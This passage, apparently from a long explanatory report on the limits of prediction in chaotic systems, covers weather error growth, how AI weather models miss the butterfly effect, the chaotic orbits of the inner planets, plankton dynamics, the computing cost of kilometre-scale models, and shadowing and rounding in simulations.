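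Their answer on the tropics is weaker. They called the suggestion speculative and argued that when errors are small enough, the scale at which they start hardly matters. That argument is relevant to the two-week limit, but it doesn't show which part of the tenfold improvement produced the extra days. Only a run with better starting data in one region or at one scale could separate the contributions.

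Sun and colleagues conceded in their reply that reducing starting errors alone would "surely not achieve" the five extra days. Forecasters would also need a nearly perfect model, because the experiment uses the same model for both runs of a pair and so treats it as perfect. Sun and colleagues added that the estimate could change once global models have grids finer than about 1 km and fully resolve thunderstorms.

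The two sides also disagreed about what fitted growth equations can show. Žagar and Szunyogh had fitted an equation separately to each scale of motion. Sun and colleagues rejected this because errors pass quickly between scales, so errors from the other scales would soon outweigh any gain from measuring one scale better. The constant β in Zhang's equation should be interpreted cautiously too. *Forecast error growth* (2024) reports that an equation with such a constant also best fits the growing differences between pairs of ensemble members in an operational forecast, and attributes the constant to random adjustments built into the model. Zhang's runs had no such adjustments, so their β must have another source. Small-scale error growth is a plausible source, but the fit alone cannot show that it is the cause.

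### From a rain cloud to the whole globe

Evidence for that source comes from where errors appear. *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) describes the growth of very small errors in three stages, following a scheme Zhang and others proposed in 2007.

1. Errors explode where moist air rises and its water vapour condenses. A tiny difference decides whether a particular cloud forms, and within 6 to 12 hours the two runs have unrelated clouds.
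2. Each cloud heats the air around it and pushes it outwards. Gravity waves, ripples that travel through the air much as waves travel over water, carry the differences away from the storms. The disturbed air then adjusts until pressure differences and the effect of the Earth's rotation roughly balance.
3. The balanced errors grow with the large weather systems until, after about two weeks, even the planet-wide wind patterns differ.

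Selz and Craig tested the scheme with a conventional model at 2.5 km resolution. They started five runs on 26 June 2021 from states that differed by a thousandth of today's uncertainty in initial conditions. The energy of the differences grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours, mostly where it was raining. After about two days it was doubling only once a day. Several AI weather models that they ran in the same way gave quite different results. The fast early growth seems to require rain. Sun and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which small random disturbances grew quickly in a model with moisture but shrank for the first 36 hours in a dry one.

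These figures allow a rough estimate of how much forecast time would be gained by making the error in the starting state a thousand times smaller. The error's energy would start at a millionth of today's starting level. A 100,000-fold increase in the first 12 hours would bring it to a tenth of that level, and it would then need a little over three doublings, at one a day, to reach it. The gain is less than four days, about what Zhang's runs gained from an error ten times smaller. The estimate rests on a single starting date, chosen for its strong thunderstorms, but it supports a limit on how far ahead weather can be predicted without relying on a fitted β.

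Today's forecasts largely skip the first two stages because their starting errors are already big enough at large scales to grow there directly. This agrees with Durran and Gingrich's finding for winter storms. Selz and co-authors estimated in 2022 that growth from small scales takes over only once starting errors fall to about a tenth of their present size. Zhang's reduced ensemble began at that threshold. Until observations bring starting errors close to it, each improvement should lengthen forecasts by nearly as much as the last.

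### The inner planets

Paired runs are useful wherever researchers trust the equations. *The predictability of advection-dominated flux-transport solar dynamo models* (2013) applied them to a model of the Sun's magnetic cycle, in which a small disturbance first settled in, then grew exponentially and finally levelled off. The planets are a cleaner case because gravity is understood far better than cloud physics.

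Jacques Laskar (1989), in *A numerical experiment on the chaotic behaviour of the Solar System*, computed 200 million years of slow changes in the shape and tilt of the planets' orbits and found a Lyapunov time of about 5 million years for the inner planets, Mercury to Mars. By the logarithmic horizon formula, an error of 15 metres in the Earth's position would grow to 150 million km, the distance from the Earth to the Sun, in 5 × ln(10¹⁰) ≈ 115 million years. The Solar System is about 40 times older than that, at 4.6 billion years.

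In *Existence of collisional trajectories of Mercury, Mars and Venus with the Earth*, Laskar and Mickaël Gastineau (2009) ran 2,501 simulations instead of a pair, each covering the next 5 billion years. The starting size of Mercury's orbit differed by only 0.38 millimetres from one run to the next, far less than astronomers can measure. At Laskar's rate of error growth, even neighbouring runs would lose all resemblance within about 170 million years. In about 1% of the runs, Mercury's orbit became elongated enough for a collision with Venus or the Sun. In one run, the disturbance spread to all the inner planets after about 3.3 billion years and made a collision with the Earth possible.

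No measurement could show which of these futures is ours, but the 1% figure is still a meaningful forecast of the odds. Like any result from paired runs, it depends on the equations used. Laskar had found in 2008 that Mercury's orbit becomes unstable more often in runs that leave out general relativity, which makes a tiny correction to Newton's law of gravity.

As in the weather, including smaller and faster parts of the solar system can shorten the prediction horizon for larger ones. In *Strong chaos induced by close encounters with Ceres and Vesta*, Laskar, Gastineau and colleagues (2011) found that the motion of these two large asteroids is strongly chaotic, and that their pull limits exact calculations of the shape of the Earth's orbit to about 60 million years.

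### Plankton without equations

Nobody has reliable equations for a food web, so Elisa Benincà, Jef Huisman and colleagues (2008) estimated a prediction horizon from measurements alone in *Chaos in a long-term experiment with a plankton community*. They kept a community from the Baltic Sea in a laboratory tank for 2,319 days, with constant light and temperature, and regularly counted its bacteria, algae and small animals. Their numbers never stabilized and varied by several orders of magnitude.

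The researchers measured error growth by finding times when the plankton community had been in nearly the same state and tracking how the later counts diverged. Each match served as a natural pair of runs. The Lyapunov time was roughly 17 days. Statistical forecasts fitted to the data were good for a few days and stopped being useful after 15 to 30 days.

Lorenz had tried the same with the atmosphere in 1969, searching weather records for similar days. *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* explains that the records were too short to contain very close matches, so he had to assume how an error's growth depends on its size. He arrived at a doubling time of less than three days. The method avoids the main weakness of paired simulations because the error growth comes from the real system. But it cannot separate chaos from counting errors or unrecorded outside disturbances,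 so the plankton figure describes practical predictability.

| System | How fast errors grow | Prediction horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Lorenz's three equations | ×2.7 in 1.1 time units | 7.6 time units, for an error growing from 0.001 to 1 |
| Individual clouds, tiny starting error | energy ×100,000 in 12 hours | 6–12 hours |
| Midlatitude weather, today's starting error | energy ×2 in about a day | about 10 days |
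| Midlatitude weather, a tenth of that error | faster at first, then the same | 13–15 days |
| Inner planets | ×2.7 in 5 million years | about 115 million years for a 15-metre error; about 60 million for the shape of the Earth's orbit with asteroids included |
| Baltic plankton in a tank | ×2.7 in about 17 days | 15–30 days |

The planets stay predictable for more than twenty Lyapunov times and the plankton for one or two, mainly because astronomers can locate a planet far more precisely than biologists can count algae. If errors in the tank grow exponentially from any starting size, counts ten times more precise would add 2.3 Lyapunov times, or about 40 days, and more than double the prediction horizon. The same improvement in weather observations would add at most five days to a ten-day horizon.

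## What AI weather models show about the limit

Experiments that run physics-based models in pairs put the limit of detailed forecasting at about two weeks. AI weather models offer a different way to check this limit, because they learn how weather changes from past records and most contain no equations of fluid motion. Two research teams have used them to examine the limit, and their results seem to conflict. One team found starting states from which an AI model could follow the real weather for about a month. The other found that AI models misrepresent how tiny errors grow, which would make them unreliable for estimating any limit.

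### Learning one step and repeating it

Most developers train their models on ERA5, a record of past weather that ECMWF built by applying one analysis method to decades of observations. They give a neural network the state of the atmosphere at one time and adjust its millions of parameters until it predicts the state a fixed step later with as little error as possible:

$$x(t+\Delta t) = N_\theta\big(x(t)\big),$$

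where x is the state, Δt the step and θ the parameters. The step is between 1 and 24 hours, most often 6, whereas a conventional model advances by seconds or minutes. For longer forecasts, the network takes its own output as its next input, so a ten-day forecast with a six-hour step needs 40 rounds.

*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) cites evaluations in which AI weather models beat the best conventional models on common accuracy measures for forecasts of up to ten days, while running 10,000 to 100,000 times faster. AI models also make it much easier to trace a forecast's error back through every step and calculate how it would change if any single number in the starting state were slightly different.

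### A month of accurate hindcasts

Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, used this calculation to search for better starting states. They worked with a small version of GraphCast, Google DeepMind's model, with grid points about 110 km apart. Beginning from the ERA5 analysis for a given date, they ran a forecast, compared it with what ERA5 recorded over the following days, and shifted the starting state in the direction that reduced the error:

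$$x_{i+1} = x_i - \eta\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_i}.$$

Here x_i is the starting state after i adjustments, 𝓛 is the squared error averaged over the whole forecast, and η sets the size of each adjustment. Fitting a long forecast all at once tends to fail, so they fitted the first two days and then extended the forecast three days at a time.

They did this for 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020, a year outside GraphCast's training data. Each fit covered 14 days. For every sixth day of the year, they extended the fitting to 32 days. This required 64-bit arithmetic because longer fits depend on finer adjustments to the starting state.

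After ten days, the squared error was on average 86% lower than in forecasts from the unadjusted analyses, with reductions of 77% to 91% across all the dates. In the 32-day set, forecasts of the 500-millibar height stayed above the usual 60% correlation threshold for 27.5 days, and some statistically significant skill remained until day 33. By the same threshold, the forecasts of Zhang and colleagues lasted 13 to 15 days when they cut the starting error to a tenth. But the adjustments were typically only about 0.3°C in temperature 1.5 km up and 5 metres in the 500-millibar height, about as large as the errors in ordinary analyses.

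Vonich and Hakim conclude that some starting states allow skilful forecasts far beyond two weeks. They think the most natural explanation is that the atmosphere itself is at least this predictable at large scales, and that errors in small-scale motions affect the large scales only weakly. They add that nobody yet knows how to find such starting states in real time.

### Tiny errors that grow too slowly

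Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, had already found a reason for caution. When they gave Pangu-Weather, Huawei's AI model, starting states that differed by tiny amounts, the differences did not show the very rapid early growth that conventional models produce in rain clouds. Taken at face value, this result would imply that better measurement can extend forecasts without limit.

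In 2026, Selz and Craig compared six AI models with very different designs to a conventional model, ICON, by giving them all the same tiny differences in starting conditions. They looked for six signs of the real butterfly effect, including fast early growth of those differences, growth concentrated where it rains, and a forecast range that levels off as the starting error shrinks. ICON showed all six signs, but none of the AI models did.

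Errors in Pangu-Weather and Aurora, a much larger model, grew from the start at the pace of large weather systems, doubling in energy about once a day, with no phase of fast growth. At that rate, reducing the starting error a thousandfold, and so its energy a millionfold, would add about 20 days to a forecast. The estimated gain in ICON is less than four days.

GraphCast and three other models did show faster early growth, but it came from numerical noise. The differences spread evenly over the globe instead of gathering in rainy regions. At small scales, they also stopped growing at less than a tenth of the difference between unrelated real weather states. AI models normally run on graphics processors, which often calculate with reduced precision, and the rounding errors can be larger than the tiny differences under study. When Selz and Craig ran two of these models, FourCastNet and NeuralGCM,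 on an ordinary processor, the fast growth disappeared. In GraphCast, the differences became about a fifth as large.

This noise can even produce what looks like a prediction limit. Selz and Craig ran 45-day forecasts with ten sizes of starting error and timed how long the differences took to reach a quarter of their maximum energy. In ICON, the forecast range levelled off at 12 to 13 days. In GraphCast, it levelled off at about 15 days on a graphics processor and 17 on an ordinary one, so GraphCast's limit is not a property of the atmosphere.

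Selz and Craig attribute the AI models' lack of fast early error growth and a prediction limit to their training data. Each analysis differs from the true state of the atmosphere by today's full uncertainty, so the data contain no examples of how a difference a thousand times smaller grows. A network trained to minimise its average error will then give nearly the same forecast for two nearly identical states. Selz and Craig also tested whether the cause could be that AI forecasts are smoother than real weather. They ran ICON on an 80 km grid, which made it about as smooth as most of the AI models, and it still showed fast early growth and a limit.

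### What coarse training data leave out

*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes coarse training data as a more specific cause. The data record the weather only every few hours, at widely spaced points and for a limited set of variables, so they omit most of the small, fast motions through which errors spread to larger scales. A network trained on such data learns the average effect of those motions but not how quickly they amplify errors. This would explain the missing error growth, and perhaps also why AI forecasts are so accurate.

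To test the idea, the researchers needed a system in which they could decide exactly what the training data contained. They chose the two-scale Lorenz 96 model, in which 8 slow variables X stand for large-scale weather and 256 fast variables Y for small-scale motions, 32 to each X:

$$\frac{dX_i}{dt} = X_{i-1}(X_{i+1}-X_{i-2}) - X_i + 20 - \sum_{j=1}^{32} Y_{i,j},$$

$$\frac{dY_{i,j}}{dt} = -100\,Y_{i,j+1}(Y_{i,j+2}-Y_{i,j-1}) - 10\,Y_{i,j} + X_i .$$

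The first term in each equation couples neighbouring variables and produces the chaos. The second is friction, which is ten times stronger for Y. The last links the two scales. One time unit corresponds to about five days of weather.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained twelve networks of the same design on output from these equations, some on X alone and others on both X and Y, with time steps from about 36 minutes to 6 hours. Like real AI weather models, the networks trained on X alone made accurate forecasts and showed slow growth of tiny errors. The network trained on both X and Y at the shortest step reproduced the fast growth, but its forecasts of X were about seven times worse than those of the network trained on X alone at the longest step.

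The learned systems had very different Lyapunov exponents. In the true equations, tiny errors in X grow at a rate of about 22 per time unit, which gives a Lyapunov time of five and a half hours. The network trained on everything had a rate of 27. The network trained on X alone at the longest step had a rate of 2.8, or a Lyapunov time of nearly two days. Its rate was too low by a factor of eight, but it still forecast well because, as in turbulence, the largest exponent has little effect on how far ahead the slow variables can be predicted.

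This experiment also shows that analysis errors are not needed to explain the missing fast growth. The networks that saw only X lacked it even though their training data came straight from the equations and contained no such errors. Training by minimising squared error does not by itself suppress fast growth either, because the networks that reproduced it were trained the same way.

The claim about forecast accuracy is less well supported. The network trained on everything had to predict 264 variables instead of 8, and it made larger errors from the start. After one 36-minute step, its average error in X was 0.038, nearly as large as the 0.048 error that the network trained on X alone made over six hours. Its forecasts may therefore be poor partly because its task was harder to learn, and not only because its errors grew faster.

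### Running the weather backwards

The same team trained networks to predict the past. They kept the design and the data but swapped input and output, so each network learned to estimate the state one step earlier. With ERA5, forecasts stayed above the 60% correlation threshold for 9.1 days and "backcasts" for 6.5 days.

Any successful backcast is surprising, because friction and heat loss make nearby states converge in some directions, and those directions become highly unstable in reverse. In Lorenz's three equations, the exponents 0.906, 0 and −14.57 change sign when time runs backwards, so errors grow 16 times faster than they do forwards. When Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran the Lorenz 96 equations in reverse, the numbers blew up in a fraction of a time unit. The Lorenz 96 networks trained only on X could still run backwards, but the network trained on everything at the shortest step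 blew up much as the equations did.

Successful backcasting is therefore evidence that the networks have learned a system without much of the small-scale friction that makes weather irreversible. Some irreversibility remains, since the past was harder to predict than the future. The difference in accuracy was largest in the tropics, where heating and friction are strongest.

Pangu-Weather, a leading AI weather model, has separate networks for steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. A forecast normally uses the 24-hour network for as many steps as possible and the others for the remaining hours. To test the effect of step size, Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran each network by itself. As the step shrank from 24 hours to 1, tiny errors grew much faster, starting at small scales and spreading to larger ones. The length of useful forecasts fell from 9.3 days to 2.0.

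This fits the coarse-data explanation, but accumulated error could also explain at least part of the loss, and more simply. A one-hour network has to run 24 times to cover a day, and each run adds error. The network also became unstable near the poles, and at the smallest scales its forecasts eventually differed from each other by more than unrelated weather states do. These differences did not reliably grow fastest where it was raining. Hassanzadeh and colleagues therefore call the growth "butterfly-like" and do not claim it is the real butterfly effect.

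Coarse data cannot be the full explanation either, because ICON kept its prediction limit on an 80 km grid. It probably did so because it contains explicit rules for when storm clouds form, so a tiny difference can still determine whether a storm develops. A neural network has to learn such rules from its data, and snapshots taken hours apart may not be enough.

### Models that generate their own randomness

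Some newer AI models produce ensembles by adding random numbers inside the network. Their developers train them to match the range of possible outcomes, so they might handle error growth better. Chen and colleagues compared four of these models with ECMWF's conventional ensemble, using 50 forecasts from each for the stormy date in June 2021 that Selz and Craig had chosen.

The results were realistic at scales of about 4,000 km and above. When an AI ensemble started with too little spread, its spread caught up with that of ECMWF's ensemble within about 12 hours and then grew at the same rate. In all four models, the scale with the largest differences also increased over time, as it should.

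Only one of the four models gave a real test at 400 km, because the spread of the other three was already close to its maximum at the start. That model, the ensemble version of NeuralGCM, started with less than a tenth of ECMWF's spread at this scale, and its spread should have caught up quickly. Instead it shrank for a few hours and then settled at a low level. Chen and colleagues conclude that AI models in general do not reproduce fast small-scale growth well. Their evidence comes mainly from one model on one date, although it agrees with the earlier experiments.

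### From a good hindcast to a longer limit

The month-long hindcasts do not by themselves show that forecasters could predict the atmosphere a month ahead. Vonich and Hakim define the limit as the time beyond which adjusting the starting state no longer reduces the error, whereas a prediction horizon depends on what a forecaster can know in advance.

The number-doubling rule that Lorenz used shows how much the two can differ. Suppose someone records whether each of the next 40 numbers in the sequence falls above or below one half. Working backwards, they can recover the starting number to about 40 binary digits, and a calculation from that number will reproduce the whole record. The rule therefore has no limit by the definition based on adjusting the starting state, even though it is chaotic. But a forecaster who knew only ten binary digits at the start would still be unable to predict the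 sequence beyond about ten steps.

Vonich and Hakim reply that GraphCast does not contain the small-scale motions of the real atmosphere. They argue that if those motions scrambled the large scales within two weeks, no starting state should allow GraphCast to follow the real weather for a month.

However, chaos gives the optimiser a way around the problem. In GraphCast, small differences double about once a day after the first few days, so a change a thousand times too small to matter can become important ten days later. The optimiser can use the weather that followed to adjust the roughly ten million numbers in the starting state, adding tiny changes that grow in time to offset disturbances GraphCast doesn't represent. This resembles the way an exact trajectory can shadow a computed one. Such tiny changes would also explain why longer fits needed 64-bit numbers.

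The 14-day fits provide some evidence for this reading. After the fitted period, errors grew about as fast as in ordinary forecasts, and the adjusted forecasts lost their advantage over unadjusted ones near day 30. That is about 16 days after the last weather data used to make them, which is close to the conventional limit.

Vonich and Hakim ruled out some simpler objections. Because GraphCast was trained on ERA5, they repeated the experiment for twelve dates using MERRA-2, NASA's separate reanalysis, both to set the starting states and to verify the forecasts. The errors fell by as much as with ERA5, or slightly more. Vonich and Hakim also showed that the improvement did not come from blurring the forecasts. Neither check addresses hindsight, because the optimiser still used the weather being forecast.

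Their test with Pangu-Weather is more informative. If the adjustments had corrected only mistakes in the analyses, another model should have benefited about as much, as happened in Vonich and Hakim's earlier study of a single heatwave in 2021. But over the 732 dates, the gain in Pangu-Weather peaked at 21% on day four, when GraphCast's was 62%, and some forecasts became worse. The test is somewhat unfair to the method, because Pangu-Weather accepts only one of GraphCast's two starting times and lacks some of its variables. Vonich and Hakim infer that the adjustments partly correct the analyses and partly compensate for GraphCast's own errors. The adjustments do seem to correct the analyses, since on average they strengthened the tropical circulation, which balloon measurements also suggest is too weak in ERA5. But adding this average adjustment to every starting state reduced errors by only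 1–2%, so nearly all of the improvement came from changes specific to each date.

A more direct test would use two runs of a detailed conventional model that start almost identically but end up with different weather. For each run, researchers could look for a starting state from which GraphCast follows it for 30 days. If they succeeded with both, this would show that a month-long hindcast is possible even where a month-long forecast is not.

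An accurate simulator can therefore give the wrong prediction horizon. Forecast scores test a model only with starting errors as large as today's, and at that size AI and conventional models agree well. Selz and Craig found no sign that the missing growth of small errors harms everyday forecasts, though they suspect it might in rare situations such as widespread thunderstorms over North America. But the limit depends on errors much smaller than today's, which neither the training data nor the scores cover. Conventional models are a better guide to those errors because they represent the physics of rising, condensing air, although no one has yet measured such small errors growing in the real atmosphere.

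## The cost of resolving fine scales and the value of long simulations

Conventional weather models use rules of thumb for clouds and eddies smaller than their grid cells. A finer grid lets a model compute more of these motions directly, and a fine enough grid would leave nothing to approximate.

### Resolving every eddy

Viscosity smooths out motion below a certain size η, which Kolmogorov's theory puts at η = L Re^(−3/4), where L is the size of the largest eddies and Re the Reynolds number. For a wind of 10 m/s and eddies a kilometre across, Valadão and colleagues put Re at about a billion, so the smallest eddies measure about 0.2 mm. A full simulation needs at least one grid point per smallest eddy in each of three directions:

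$$N \approx \left(\frac{L}{\eta}\right)^3 = Re^{9/4} \approx 10^{20}.$$

The time steps must be short too, because common numerical methods fail if the air crosses more than about one grid cell per step. At wind speed U, a step can last at most η/U. The largest eddies turn over in L/U, so one turnover takes L/η = Re^(3/4) steps, or about six million. Multiplying points by steps gives

$$Re^{9/4}\times Re^{3/4} = Re^3 \approx 10^{27}$$

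point-updates, for 100 seconds of weather in a single cubic kilometre.

The fastest listed computer in November 2026 was LineShine in Shenzhen. The Vanguard USA's *Chinese Team Wins 2026 ACM Gordon Bell Prize* (2026) gives its speed on a standard test as 2.198 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. If each update of a point took a thousand operations, LineShine would need about 14,000 years to simulate those 100 seconds of weather. Storing the wind at every point would take about four billion terabytes. Valadão and colleagues conclude that no conceivable model of the atmosphere will come close to resolving the smallest eddies.

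Such a simulation would extend the forecast very little. In the shell model of Bandak and colleagues, thermal noise made eddies unpredictable after 3.4 turnovers, which is less than six minutes for the largest eddies here.

### Global models near one kilometre

Halving a weather model's horizontal spacing quadruples the number of columns of air and halves the time step, so the same forecast takes eight times as much computation. Doubling the number of vertical levels as well would raise the factor to sixteen. In *Computing the Full Earth System at 1km Resolution*, Klocke, Frauen and colleagues (2025) ran ICON with 90 atmospheric levels at spacings of both 10 km and 1.25 km. The finer version has 64 times as many columns and a time step of 10 seconds instead of 75, so it takes 480 times as much computation, compared with 512 times for three halvings at a factor of eight each.

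Extra processors can share the extra columns, but they cannot compute the time steps in parallel, because each step starts from the result of the one before. So each halving of the spacing halves the model's speed, even with four times as many processors. Adding processors at a fixed spacing also brings diminishing gains. When Klocke and colleagues used ten times as many chips for the 1.25 km model, it ran 4.5 times as fast.

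Their fastest run simulated 145.7 days per day of computing. It used 20,480 chips, most of the JUPITER supercomputer in Germany, and included the atmosphere, ocean, vegetation and carbon cycle. It won the 2025 Gordon Bell Prize for Climate Modelling, an award for advances in large-scale computing. In *ICON team receives international recognition for groundbreaking achievements in high-performance computing*, the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology says this is fast enough to simulate a decade per month. But Klocke and colleagues timed only three simulated hours, which took a little over a minute, and they excluded start-up time and wrote no output during the run, so a full decade would probably take somewhat longer.

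The Chinese weather model SD3, a finalist for the 2026 climate prize, reached 205.7 simulated days per day at 1.5 km on 24,576 accelerator chips, according to 赵 (2026) in *2026年度戈登·贝尔气候建模奖发布，中国企业首次入围*. The table compares these runs with two earlier ones that Klocke and colleagues list. The last column uses the factor-of-eight rule to estimate each model's speed at 1.25 km on the same machine.

| Model | Grid spacing | Computer | Simulated days per day | Estimate at 1.25 km |
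|---|---|---|---|---|
| NICAM, atmosphere and land | 3.5 km | 26% of Fugaku | about 365 | 17 |
| SCREAM, atmosphere and land | 3.25 km | 87% of Frontier | 458 | 26 |
| SD3, weather | 1.5 km | 24,576 accelerators | 205.7 | 119 |
| ICON, with ocean and carbon cycle | 1.25 km | 20,480 JUPITER chips | 145.7 | 145.7 |

Klocke and colleagues measured energy use only for a 10 km version without ocean biology and chemistry. It used 2.6 to 3.3 kilowatt-hours per simulated day on graphics processors and 11.2 on ordinary processors. At JUPITER's limit of 680 watts per chip, the 1.25 km run would draw at most 14 megawatts and use at most 2.3 megawatt-hours per simulated day. Multiplying the measured figures for graphics processors by 512 gives a roughly similar 1.3 to 1.7 megawatt-hours. At 2.3 megawatt-hours per day, a simulated year would take about 840 megawatt-hours, excluding cooling and other equipment.

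### What a finer grid improves

At 40 km resolution, a model must estimate the combined effect of thunderstorms from statistics. Near 1 km, it can compute the larger storms directly, along with the winds around individual mountains and the ocean eddies that carry heat and carbon. Klocke and colleagues give the example of land that warms during the day and sets off afternoon storms, which affect how plants grow and take up carbon. A model that represents these processes directly should give better rainfall statistics, and perhaps a better estimate of how they will change as the climate warms.

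A finer grid can also improve forecasts by removing model errors, but only up to the horizon set by errors in the starting state. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a pair of runs at 3 km drifted apart about as fast as a pair at 9 km. The 1.25 km version of ICON has about 30 billion cells in the atmosphere alone, and no observing network measures most of them. 赵 reports that SD3's forecasts of the 500-millibar height stay above the usual 60% correlation threshold for ten days, longer than those of the leading European and American models. Zhang and colleagues also found a horizon of about ten days with today's starting errors. But SD3's routine forecasts use a 12 km grid, so its ten-day result doesn't show how well the 1.5 km version performs.

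For climate statistics, resolution competes with the length of the run. If an observable has standard deviation σ and takes a time τ to lose its memory of earlier values, its average over a run of length T has a sampling error of roughly

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\tau}{T}} .$$

On a fixed computing budget, halving the grid spacing cuts the simulated period to an eighth and makes this error 2.8 times larger. The finer model may have less bias, but its averages are noisier. The 10 km version of ICON reached 1,207 simulated days per day on 512 chips, using less than 1/300 of the chip time per simulated day that the 1.25 km version needed.

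Longer runs near 1 km are becoming possible. Klocke and colleagues plan a 13-month run at 1.25 km. They estimate that the whole of JUPITER could run two thirty-year warming scenarios three times each in about half a year. ECMWF's *DestinE's Climate Change Adaptation Digital Twin shortlisted for the ACM Gordon Bell* (2025) describes another finalist for the 2025 prize, whose kilometre-scale simulations cover several decades.

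### A protein followed for a millisecond

A thirty-year climate run lasts roughly a thousand times longer than a detailed weather forecast can stay accurate. Molecular dynamics simulations, which track every atom in a molecule and the surrounding water, run much further past their prediction horizon. Atoms vibrate so quickly that each time step can last only about 2.5 femtoseconds (2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ seconds). In *Atomic-Level Characterization of the Structural Dynamics of Proteins*, Shaw and colleagues (2010) simulated a small protein called BPTI for a millisecond, or 400 billion steps of that length, on Anton, a computer designed for molecular dynamics.

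The exact positions of the atoms become unpredictable almost at once. In *Chaos in Protein Dynamics*, Braxenthaler, Unger and colleagues (1997) shifted the atoms of a protein fragment by as little as a billionth of an ångström. Within two picoseconds, the shifted and unshifted fragments differed by about one ångström, which is about the width of an atom. If BPTI behaves similarly, the millisecond run was about 500 million times as long as the prediction horizon.

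The run was still informative because its purpose was to learn how the protein behaves in general. BPTI moved back and forth between a few distinct shapes, and these changes were more than a thousand times slower than the small movements within each shape. The timing of any particular change has no predictive value. But the list of shapes and the share of time spent in each could be accurate if the formulas for the forces between atoms are good enough and the computed trajectory is typical of those the exact equations produce.

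### When an exact trajectory stays close

Shadowing is the usual reason for trusting such runs. Take the rule "double the number and drop the whole-number part", and suppose a computer makes an error eₙ of at most δ at each step. Let dₙ be the difference between an exact trajectory and the computed one. Then dₙ₊₁ = 2dₙ − eₙ, and solving for dₙ repeatedly gives

$$d_n = \frac{e_n}{2}+\frac{e_{n+1}}{4}+\frac{e_{n+2}}{8}+\dots, \qquad |d_n|\le\delta .$$

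So some exact trajectory stays within δ of the computed one forever. Its starting point is slightly different, just enough to offset all the later errors. A tiny change at the start can offset an error made at step 50, because the rule doubles that change fifty times.

Errors along a system's shrinking directions die out by themselves. If every direction steadily stretches or steadily shrinks, a theorem guarantees shadowing for all time. Many systems don't meet this condition, but shadowing can still last a long time in them. Hammel, Yorke and Grebogi (1987), in *Do Numerical Orbits of Chaotic Dynamical Processes Represent True Orbits?*, proved that an exact trajectory of a simple one-variable rule stayed within 10⁻⁸ of a computed one for ten million steps.

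Shadowing breaks down when errors along some direction grow for a while and then shrink. Dawson, Grebogi and colleagues (1994) described this problem in *Obstructions to Shadowing When a Lyapunov Exponent Fluctuates about Zero*, and expected it to be common in systems with many variables. Weather models and protein simulations both have a great many, so their users probably can't rely on shadowing over long runs. Even where shadowing holds, it doesn't show that the equations in the computer describe the real system.

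### When rounding ruins the statistics

An exact trajectory can also be very untypical. The doubling rule is an extreme example. Computers store numbers in binary, and each doubling shifts the digits one place to the left. An ordinary 64-bit number has 53 significant binary digits, so a number between one half and one reaches exactly zero after at most 53 steps and stays there. The computer makes no rounding error, so its trajectory is an exact solution. But almost every real starting number has infinitely many binary digits and gives a long-run average of one half, whereas the computed average tends to zero. Lorenz's simplified rule for successive peaks also reaches zero on a computer in the same way.

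Boghosian, Coveney and Wang (2019) studied a family of such rules in *A New Pathology in the Simulation of Chaotic Dynamical Systems on Digital Computers*. They multiplied by a number β instead of 2 and compared the computed averages with the known exact ones. When β was an even whole number, the long-run behaviour was completely wrong. When β was not a whole number, some averages were off by up to 14%, with no obvious sign of failure. Odd whole numbers gave much smaller errors. Boghosian and colleagues concluded that higher precision would not fix the problem, and warned that it might also affect simulations of turbulence and molecules.

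That warning may be too strong for large models. A computer can represent only finitely many states, so any computed run without randomness must eventually repeat itself, and with one variable it may do so quickly. *Periodic Orbits in Chaotic Systems Simulated at Low Precision* (Klöwer, Coveney and colleagues, 2023) found that in a single-scale version of Lorenz 96, the time before a run repeats grew exponentially with the number of variables. It also found that rounding up or down at random prevented cycles even at low precision. A climate model with millions of variables should therefore never repeat in practice. It is harder to establish whether its averages match those of the exact equations, because nobody knows the exact averages.

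### Undecidable futures and the effect of noise

Even unlimited precision would not make every long-run question answerable. Moore (1990), in *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems*, showed that a single particle moving in three dimensions can act as a Turing machine, an idealised computer with an endless memory tape. The digits of the particle's position encode the tape, and its motion shifts and changes them as a program would. The particle enters a certain region if and only if the program stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide for every program whether it will stop. So no procedure can decide for every starting point whether the particle will enter the region, even if the starting point is known exactly.

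Long-run statistics can also be impossible to compute. In *Noise vs Computational Intractability in Dynamics*, Braverman, Grigo and Rojas (2012) described simple systems whose invariant measures no algorithm can compute, and proved that adding a small amount of random noise generally makes these measures computable. The noiseless systems encode computations in unlimited digits of their state. Noise of size ε scrambles every digit that represents a distance smaller than ε, so the system has only limited memory.

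A rough version of the calculation divides the possible states into cells about as small as the noise and estimates the probability Pᵢⱼ of moving from cell i to cell j in one step. The long-run share of time πⱼ in each cell then satisfies

$$\pi_j = \sum_i \pi_i P_{ij},$$

which is an ordinary set of linear equations. Noise therefore makes a single trajectory harder to predict but can make its statistics easier to compute. Real fluids always contain thermal noise, so Moore's construction is probably no obstacle to forecasting their statistics.

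The number of cells is a much bigger problem. Lorenz's three equations with a hundred divisions per variable need a million cells, which a laptop can handle. The state of the 1.25 km version of ICON consists of about 790 billion numbers, and splitting the range of each in half would give a cell count more than 200 billion digits long. For systems of that size, researchers still have to estimate the statistics from long simulations, and they check the estimates against observations because no theorem guarantees that the run was long enough.

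## Measuring the starting state

A weather model needs a starting value for every variable at every grid point, and nobody has measured most of these values. ECMWF's 9 km model has 6,599,680 columns of air with 137 levels each, according to *IFS*, a model description from the German climate computing centre (DKRZ). That makes about 900 million grid points, and temperature, humidity and two components of wind at each point require about 3.6 billion values. *From space to forecast* (Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ECMWF receives about 800 million observations a day and makes about 60 million of them available to its forecasting system after quality control. That is about one usable observation a day for every 60 starting values.

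Most observations come from satellites, which detect radiation and do not measure temperature or humidity directly. Forecasters fill the gaps with data assimilation, which combines new observations with a short forecast from the previous analysis, or estimate of the atmosphere's state. If balloons measured a storm over North America yesterday, the short forecast carries that information over the Atlantic, where there are few instruments. The next forecast starts from the new analysis.

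### Averaging a forecast and a measurement

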